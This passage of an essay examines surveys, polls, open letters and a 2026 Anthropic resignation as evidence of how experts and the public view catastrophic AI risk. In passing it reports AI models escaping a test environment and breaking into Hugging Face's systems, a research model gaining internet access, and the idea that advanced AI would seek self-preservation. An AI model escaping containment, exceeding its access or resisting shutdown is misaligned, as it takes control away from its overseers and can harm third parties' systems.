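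The order of topics in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* depends on how the team divided the answers. Karanam, the main coder, read thousands of them and acknowledged that subjective judgement had shaped the categories. The team separated "existential risk" from "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment". Together these four cover up to 10.4 percent of answers, about as many as the largest single category. But the team also divided worries about who profits. Concentration of power, inequality, the profit motive and the technology companies together cover up to 13 percent. The survey is therefore weak evidence for the exact order of the topics. It is much better evidence that no single worry dominates, and that about nine in ten researchers named something other than losing control of AI.

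Nearly a quarter of the answers were about what people would do with AI, whether through malice, carelessness or blind trust. This concern is closer to Persson and Savulescu's doubts about human beings than to Yudkowsky's fear of AI itself. However, Karanam noted that few respondents described who would misuse AI or how.

Researchers' main worries also varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. AGI is usually understood as AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Half of the researchers agreed that it is inevitable, and about 5 percent of that half named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. Those who thought it was not inevitable were five times as likely as those who thought it was to worry most about hype.

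### Where researchers and the public agree

The UCL team took some of its other questions from British public surveys. Researchers and the public most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more about benefits. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 36 percent of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, a view held by less than 1 percent of the researchers in the UCL survey. Twenty-eight percent of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9 percent of researchers.

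*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compares the views of 5,410 U.S. adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. Pew recruits its public panel by selecting home addresses at random, and it found the experts among authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Both groups answered between August and October 2024.

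| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in my own life | 57% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

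These results do not fit well with the deficit model, in which public worry comes from ignorance. Experts were at least as worried as the public about misinformation and bias. The public was more pessimistic about jobs overall, but 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. The experts know the technology better and may therefore see benefits that others miss. They are also far more likely to make a living from it, which may influence their views, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

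Both groups worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier.

### Experts who have not heard the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed experts about the AI safety community's ideas. Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

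Of the 111 experts, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures add up to 121 percent, so at least a fifth of the experts probably agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves concern and that other people exaggerate it, so agreeing with the first statement commits a researcher to little.

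Only 21 percent of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The term refers to the argument, which rationalists made against Charles Stross, that an advanced AI would try to keep itself running whatever its final goal was. About half of the experts agreed that a drive for self-preservation would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, so some who did not know the term well still accepted the idea.

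Experts who knew AI safety terms worried more, and Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This explanation applies the deficit model to experts. However, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample also included a few safety researchers, mostly from Field's own fellowship programme, who both know the terms and worry about the risks.

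Field also tested whether reading would change experts' minds. Each expert read one of four short texts, including a passage from Bill Joy's *Wired* essay and a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts had a clear effect. This result does not support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, though a reading of less than five minutes is a weak test.

### What the 63 percent contains

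In September 2026, days after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic put the danger of extinction in the headlines, Politico published a poll on it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Politico's summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day." The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15. Seventeen percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk of it and 26 percent a moderate risk.

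The Polish news site Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reports that another 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent saw none, which leaves about 15 percent who gave no opinion. The headline figure would be 78 percent if it included people who saw a very small risk, since they also think that AI *could* destroy humanity. It would be 37 percent if it included only those who thought the risk significant or worse.

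Forty-eight percent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models, 31 percent favoured continuing and 22 percent did not know. People who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 favoured a pause by 58 percent to 28. Donald Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, with 44 percent for a pause and 40 percent against, although the two groups saw similar levels of danger. They may disagree about a pause because they differ on whether China would pause too or whether they trust the government to enforce it.

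### One hundred researchers, four answers

An example with invented numbers shows how such different figures can describe the same opinions. Imagine 100 researchers:

- **Forty** put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 percent. They worry most about misinformation, because they already see it every day.
- **Three** put the chance at 30 percent and worry about extinction most.
- **Fifty-seven** put the chance at 1 percent and worry most about jobs, bias or something else. Of these, 34 still think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, since a 1 percent chance of losing everyone is a lot, and 20 would call it a "moderate" risk.

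| Question | Kind of question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What one thing worries you most? | Open | 3 name extinction |
| How likely is extinction? | Probability | 43 say at least 10 percent |
| How great is the risk? | Choice from a scale | 63 say moderate or greater |
| Should researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | Agree or disagree | 77 agree |

The people in the example are answering consistently, because each question measures something different. The open question records the one main worry that first comes to mind, not how likely the person thinks anything else is. A probability question measures belief, but not how much time the person spends thinking about it. An agree-or-disagree question measures whether people accept a statement someone else wrote, which they can do without ranking that concern against any other.

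The first forty people may have named misinformation rather than extinction because people also worry about what is close, certain or within their power to change. A critic could still call their answer unreasonable if "worries you most" means "does the most expected harm", since a 10 percent chance of extinction is far worse in expected loss of life than any plausible amount of misinformation. But readers cannot tell from a survey whether someone has thought hard about the 10 percent or simply picked a round number, so neither answer is automatically the better guide to what that person believes.

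*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely chose two other issues. Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives.

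In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They ranked overreliance on AI and its unsafe use twentieth by severity, but eighth when they chose the three risks that concerned them most. This difference arose partly because each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from the full list.

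### How wording changes the result

Surveys have asked experts for probabilities since at least 2012, when Müller and Bostrom began polling four groups of them about superintelligence for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The best-known later example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published AI papers. Progress has since overtaken many of its forecasts, but the survey is still useful as an experiment on wording. It asked some respondents, chosen at random, in what year there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked others for the probability that this would happen within a given number of years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34.

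Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of the authors surveyed gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that an organisation focused on existential risk had run the survey, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes a single number from the survey. But the answer to a single open question is also incomplete, because a person who names misinformation may also give extinction a one-in-ten chance.

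Probability estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. For one version of the 2023 question, the average answer was 16.2 percent, well above the median of 5 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5 percent on a similar question among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, even before the event began.

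Wording also seems to matter when pollsters ask the public about a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven". Politico's poll found only 48 percent in favour almost a year later, when the danger was far more prominent in the news. The institute's wording includes a reason for the pause and a condition for ending it, which probably explains much of the difference. Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing, but many people may want something in between. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on another poll published the same week, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

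Results are steadier when pollsters ask about the pace of AI in similar words. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63 percent chose "too quickly" and only 2 percent "too slowly". In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, after the September warnings, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64 percent, as reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The pollsters use different methods, so small changes mean little, but the February and May polls show that most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before extinction became front-page news.

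### Who worries about inequality and power

Questions about inequality and concentrated power show the same effect. The percentages below come from different questions, so a larger percentage does not mean that a group is more worried.

| Group | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Concentration of power is my main worry | 3.9% |
| AI researchers, 2024 (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Inequality is my main worry | 3.8% |
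| AI experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Centralisation of power is among my top three concerns | 23.5% |
| AI experts at universities, 2024 (McClain and colleagues) | Little or no confidence in companies | 60% |
| AI experts at companies, 2024 (McClain and colleagues) | Little or no confidence in companies | 39% |
| US public, 2024 (McClain and colleagues) | Little or no confidence in companies | 59% |

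When the experts picked their top three from the 24 risks, centralisation of power came second, behind weapons and cyberattacks. Almost 25 percent of the experts picked it, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if they had chosen at random. The experts also estimated an 18 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030, falling to 11 percent if governments and companies took sensible precautions. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy, so these estimates include outcomes far less severe than extinction.

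Some of the experts argued that precautions would help less here because the companies developing AI are also the best placed to profit from it. They doubted that regulators or markets, which Joy's critics had trusted, would easily undo that advantage. Most of the UCL researchers also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and a large majority worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others.

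Men and women also differ in their worries about fairness. Among the UCL researchers, 8 percent of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of men. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 63 percent of male experts and 36 percent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), half of the male experts thought AI's designers took women's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27 percent of the women. Pew surveyed too few Black or Hispanic experts to report their views separately. Surveys of experts therefore reproduce the field's imbalance, and an average of all experts mostly reflects men's opinions.

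Americans' most common economic worry about AI is job loss. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in March that 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. In open interviews, people also brought up companies' motives. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* quotes a 75-year-old Democrat in New Jersey who thought many companies meant well but that "profit is their bottom line". A 41-year-old Republican in Colorado doubted that any company considers whether it should build something as well as whether it can.

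In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 46.2 percent of Americans disagreed with the statement that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

### What polls leave out

A good poll reaches people no other forum reaches. Pew's method gives nearly every American adult a chance of being selected, including those who would never join a mailing list or spend four days at a citizens' assembly. Each answer also counts equally, whether or not the person is confident or well connected.

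But respondents cannot change the questions. Someone who thinks the public should own the AI companies could not say so in Politico's survey. The UCL survey's open question gave people more freedom, but the researchers still decided how to group the answers. Sponsors also choose what to ask and when, and some, such as the Future of Life Institute, want a particular policy.

Survey respondents also do not hear one another. The 22 percent who told Politico they did not know whether to pause AI gave a reasonable answer to a hard question. In a citizens' panel, they could have asked an expert or listened to someone who disagreed, and their opinions might have changed a great deal. For example, fear of uncontrollable AI was common among people who answered the Swiss assembly's invitation but barely appeared in its proposals.

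Some surveys of experts are better designed. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which specialists answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round they read one another's reasons and can revise their ratings. This helps separate real disagreements from misunderstandings, and anonymity makes it harder for famous participants to dominate. Non-experts could also take part, but organisers would have to explain the subject first, as they do for a citizens' panel.

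The same specialists judged that AI's users and the people it affects were the most vulnerable to its risks, and that developers and governments were mostly responsible for dealing with those risks. One wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". This is a reason not to blame the public, but it also describes people with no influence over decisions that affect them. Few researchers see that lack of influence as the main problem. Only about four of the 3,718 people who answered the UCL team's open question named the lack of public involvement.

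In the Wisconsin survey, Americans thought that 57 percent of the focus in policy debates should be on science and 42 percent on the public's values, so the public does not demand complete control either. Collins and Evans proposed a similar division, with a substantial place for each. An opinion poll can record the public's values, but it gives the public no part in the decision. Americans had answered dozens of polls about AI by September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders complained at a forum in Washington that the public had had "virtually no input" into AI, as Common Dreams reported.

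## From expert open letters to a mass audience, 2023 to 2026

People who sign an open letter endorse words that somebody else wrote, as poll respondents do, but they sign under their own names, so readers can see who agrees. The organisers can also choose whom to ask. Between 2023 and 2025, two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, published three letters about advanced AI. The last had a far wider range of supporters than the first.

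### Three letters

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 22, 2023 | May 30, 2023 | October 22, 2025 |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
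| Who could sign | Anyone, through an online form | Experts and public figures whose signatures the organisers confirmed | Anyone, through an online form |
| Signatures | 31,810 | Hundreds | 71,390 or 134,015, depending on the count |
| Prominent signers | Researchers, professors, chief executives | Heads of leading AI companies, leading AI scientists | Clergy, actors, royalty, political figures of left and right |

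The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not quickly agree to one. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the letter with advice from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The other signers first learned of it when they were asked to sign. Within nine days they included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. But the letter leaked early, and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to sign.

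The drafters wrote that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They assigned most of the work to AI labs, independent experts and regulators, and none to ordinary citizens. The institute cited Asilomar as a precedent, though the public had almost no part there either. The drafters also cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who objected within days that the letter focused on imagined future machines and neglected the people AI was already harming.

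Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signers. The statement required nothing of them. None of the three had signed the pause letter, which would have required them to stop work. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement.

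The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes its aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. A researcher may worry in private and assume that colleagues would laugh. Once the most respected people in the field have signed, worried researchers know that others share their fear, and that everyone else knows it too. The organisers classed 30 of the first 50 signatories as AI scientists. Most of the rest worked for technology companies or universities. One was a member of Congress, and none was a cleric or an entertainer.

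The Superintelligence Statement was the Future of Life Institute's second letter. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it the day it came out. Hardin's list of signers for the institute, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), includes two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The organisers said the dispute was no longer "nerds versus the nerds", according to The Independent's *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance*.

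The text was short enough that people could sign it for different reasons. Fry objected to a power nobody could understand or control. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another actor, complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Mark Beall called superintelligence without safeguards "power without moral restraint", which is close to Persson and Savulescu's fear.

Only the third letter made public consent a condition. It did not say how to establish "strong public buy-in", and a poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly could each give a different answer. Alongside the letter, the institute published a poll in which 5 percent of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the 95 percent also includes anyone who wants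 superintelligence with some regulation and anyone who had no opinion.

### What the letters achieved

No leading company announced a six-month pause in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, assessing its own campaign, credited its letter with adding to momentum for regulation and said UNESCO had used it to press governments on its ethical principles for AI. UNESCO had adopted those principles before the letter. Amodei later defended the companies' refusal to pause. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as saying that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks.

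The extinction statement made the subject respectable, because officials could hardly dismiss extinction as science fiction after the heads of three leading AI companies had signed. It had much less effect on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, called it the most successful attempt so far to draw attention to the danger, but found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both 2023 letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

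Trippenbach and colleagues, who worked for campaign groups and wanted stronger regulation, then tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about extinction had the least in every demographic group. One explanation the team offered is that people respond to dangers they can connect to their own lives. In the 1980s a film about nuclear war could move audiences who had seen pictures of Hiroshima, but there were no such pictures of an AI takeover.

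The third letter produced no prohibition. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition, while the institute's index of its letters lists 134,015. The counts probably date from different times. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the signers had not explained how a prohibition would work. Scott Alexander replied that agreement on a goal can motivate people to work out the details. That is reasonable for a first step, but the details here include how to stop a rival country, and Vinge and the critics of Joy thought any ban would fail on that problem. The letter's most visible result was a list of allies from both parties, which the institute soon used again.

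### Protests and a petition from inside

Street protest attracted far fewer people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes Stop the AI Race, a protest march that halted outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. Anyone could have joined, but most of the marchers were men and nearly all were white, much like the respondents to LessWrong's census. One of their demands was that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did.

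On April 10 someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Many people on social media cheered the attack, mostly out of anger at billionaires.

Campaigners disagreed about whether to seek wider public support. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the group Humans First, argued that hundreds of people will turn out over jobs, children, surveillance and data centres, but not over extinction. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, feared that a movement covering so many issues would drop extinction from its demands and damage the experts' credibility.

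In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). That month OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause yet, but wanted one to be possible later.

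### One resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

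The Associated Press reported in *"Gambling with our lives"* (2026) that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The newsletter Understanding AI later reported over 170 million views. X can count the same reader more than once, so views can overstate the number of readers, but the audience was still very large. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon, the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned him on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ asked Matt Damon about human extinction.

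Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that current models posed no such threat, but that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying the worst that current models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage a lot of infrastructure. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* noted that the line about extinction was the one that spread.

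On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a plan in three steps:

1. **Outside evaluators** would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee.
2. **Companies in democratic countries** would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. **Democratic governments** would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Huamani (2026) explained in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all agreed that development should slow down.

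Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In the same interview, which Mint's *'World has to work together...'* summarised, he said that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for advanced AI, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, questioned Amodei's motives.

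The second step of the plan raises an old worry again about who controls the technology. Amodei wanted the government to waive antitrust law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products. The law exists partly because companies that limit competition among themselves can raise prices and keep newcomers out. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the outside evaluators but insisted that a handful of organisations not control AI. Altman thought the companies could begin without a waiver.

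### Sanders and Bannon on one bill

On September 15, a week after Coxon's post, the Future of Life Institute held an all-day "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. In March it had published 33 principles for a movement of the same name, one of which was that humans must stay in charge of AI. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported that nearly 300 people filled a ballroom to hear politicians, actors, clergy of several denominations and child safety campaigners. Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also came. Despite its name, the event was a rally with invited speakers and had little in common with a citizens' assembly.

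Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and hoped that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced development. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to end exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and expel Chinese citizens from American laboratories. His proposals conflict with the one for a treaty, because a treaty requires China's cooperation and some way for each side to check on the other.

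Sanders and Bannon did agree about who was making the decisions. Common Dreams quotes Sanders saying that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all of them. Bannon said the industry's leaders had money and power but not the public's trust. A shared opponent can bring a coalition together for a day, but its members must also agree on what a law should contain if they want to pass one.

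### How governments responded

On September 14 Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium, saying China would overtake the United States. Chinese officials dismissed the American executives' warnings as "fearmongering", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety.

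Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, attributed the administration's position to technology investors, who he said had helped pay for Trump's return to office and expected freedom to develop AI as they wished in exchange. Donations might explain some of the reluctance, but fear of losing a race with China can lead to the same policy without them. The House began a seven-week recess soon afterward.

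Diplomacy advanced slightly after Trump and Xi met later in September. The United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). AI safety was on the agenda before Coxon resigned, so it is unclear how much his post contributed. OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it explained that it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, a more direct cause than public pressure.

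### Why this warning spread

Other insiders had said similar things. In 2000 Bill Joy used his standing in the computer industry to raise the alarm. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent AI scientists, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI after losing faith in its judgement. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and wrote that "the world is in peril". Coxon was less eminent than Hinton and less senior than many who had spoken before him, so his rank cannot explain the difference.

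Coxon's wording may have helped, because he named one danger, a deadline and the people who feared it, whereas Sharma had warned of AI along with other dangers. Hubinger, who still worked at the company, then confirmed Coxon's most shocking sentence and added a number to it. Readers who might have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled former employee could now see a senior colleague publicly agreeing with him.

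Nathan Lambert, who builds and writes about AI models, put more emphasis on timing in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, because they had not spread beyond their own communities. The summer's break-ins and AI's advances in mathematics had since made it easier for fear to spread. Americans were also angry about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI requires. The Hugging Face incident gave people something they could picture, which Trippenbach and colleagues had said warnings of extinction lacked.

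Arithmetic supports Lambert's comparison. If every thousand people who see a post bring in 900 more, a post that starts with a thousand readers ends with 10,000. If they bring in 990, it ends with 100,000. If they bring in more than a thousand, the audience keeps growing until there are no new people left to reach. If people are slightly more willing to share one warning than another, it can therefore reach a far larger audience, even if the two are equally good.

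Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though. Joe Benton, a former teammate of Coxon's at the International Mathematical Olympiad, left Anthropic's safety team in late August, after the same incidents, but Coxon led the news. Wording, Hubinger's reply, publicity and luck probably all contributed, but one case is not enough to tell how much each mattered.

The reaction also qualifies the finding that extinction is a poor message, since the message drew a larger audience than any warning about jobs had. But Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what makes people act, whereas Coxon's view counts and interviews measure attention. The polls taken that month recorded fear and support for a pause, neither of which requires the respondent to do anything.

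### Whether the alarm was organised

Some defenders of rapid development said the resignation was part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that would favour the biggest companies. They pointed to effective altruists, whose donors fund many of the groups that spread Coxon's message. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. They quickly promoted what he wrote.

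Lambert accepted that there was organisation, but called it "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Lambert suspected that he had also asked advocacy groups to share the posts. The same day, the podcaster Joe Rogan released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns of the same danger. Yet Lambert thought nobody involved had expected such a response. Campaigners with more money and more famous names had spent years trying to reach a mass audience, so organisation alone does not explain the 170 million views.

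Organised publicity affects who gets heard, but not whether the warning is true. Coxon had lived among London's rationalists and knew people who could find him a newspaper and an audience. A content moderator in Nairobi who resigned over the disturbing material that AI companies pay people to label would probably have had neither.

### Whether the story serves the industry

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argued that the industry itself had imposed the story of AI as a destroyer of humanity. In his account, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. The warning flatters the people who sell AI, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Ball was dismayed that journalists rarely asked how Coxon and Hubinger could know what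 they claimed. He quoted Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months and would have had to stay six to own any of his shares. He therefore had no stake in raising Anthropic's value. The warning is also far older than these companies, and the industry was divided over it. Huang, who profits from nearly every large AI project, condemned the warnings, though he would have had good reason to welcome them if they were simply advertising.

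Ball's argument about expertise is stronger. Coxon's posts made several kinds of claim, and his job qualified him to make only some of them. He was a good witness to what his colleagues believed and said in private, and Hubinger supported him on that. He could also report how the companies worked. He told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what growing pressure would make it do. His years in pretraining gave him much less authority on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, a question that has no core-set in Collins and Evans's sense.

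Insiders may even be worse placed than outsiders to judge some of the risks. Lambert wrote that people at the leading companies work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts, though he accepted that Coxon was sincere. He considered extinction too unlikely to discuss but thought AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological disasters worth debating. He argued, much as Max More had in 1998, that people must still allocate computers and make decisions, which would slow a self-improving AI. However, he conceded that the same insiders had foreseen AI's abilities better than he had. That record is some reason to listen to them about the next few years, but a weaker reason to trust a figure such as 10 percent.

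### A danger without a scenario

An interviewer on the New York Times podcast The Daily asked Coxon how AI could extinguish humanity. He admitted that "the concrete scenario is actually a tough question", then suggested that a future model might hack a military drone and use it to kill people, which would fall far short of human extinction. Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of the internet, was struck by how hard Coxon found the question. Zuckerman wrongly names OpenAI as the employer Coxon had just left, but the error does not affect his argument.

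People who share Coxon's fear often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. The comparison explains why a vague forecast can still be right if a machine is much more capable than people and works against them. But the two sides mostly disagree about whether anyone will build such a machine. A concrete scenario is also useful because, unlike a probability, it has steps that critics can attack and governments can try to block.

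Zuckerman preferred to talk about "P(dystopia)", a phrase he took from the AI critic Gary Marcus, and he described how a dystopia could develop. In his account, news organisations lose readers to AI summaries, put up paywalls and block the programs that collect text for AI companies. Unreliable sites stay open, so chatbots rely on them more. One audit found that an error-filled hobbyist site had supplied 39 percent of ChatGPT's voting advice in Quebec. Power then passes to the companies that control information and to the governments that can pressure them. Zuckerman wanted AI companies to pay a compulsory fee to support journalism.

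He added that a government able to manipulate its public indefinitely could hold people in "unfreedom for eternity". Such a tyranny would also be an existential risk. The first steps in Zuckerman's scenario are already visible, which makes them easier to study and fix. The last step, from bad information to permanent tyranny, is nearly as speculative as Coxon's drone.

### Who can speak from inside

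Coxon rejected the label of whistleblower because he had revealed no secrets and had only repeated in public what researchers said to one another. Someone with evidence about a particular model or a skipped test is in a harder position, because the most useful evidence is often confidential.

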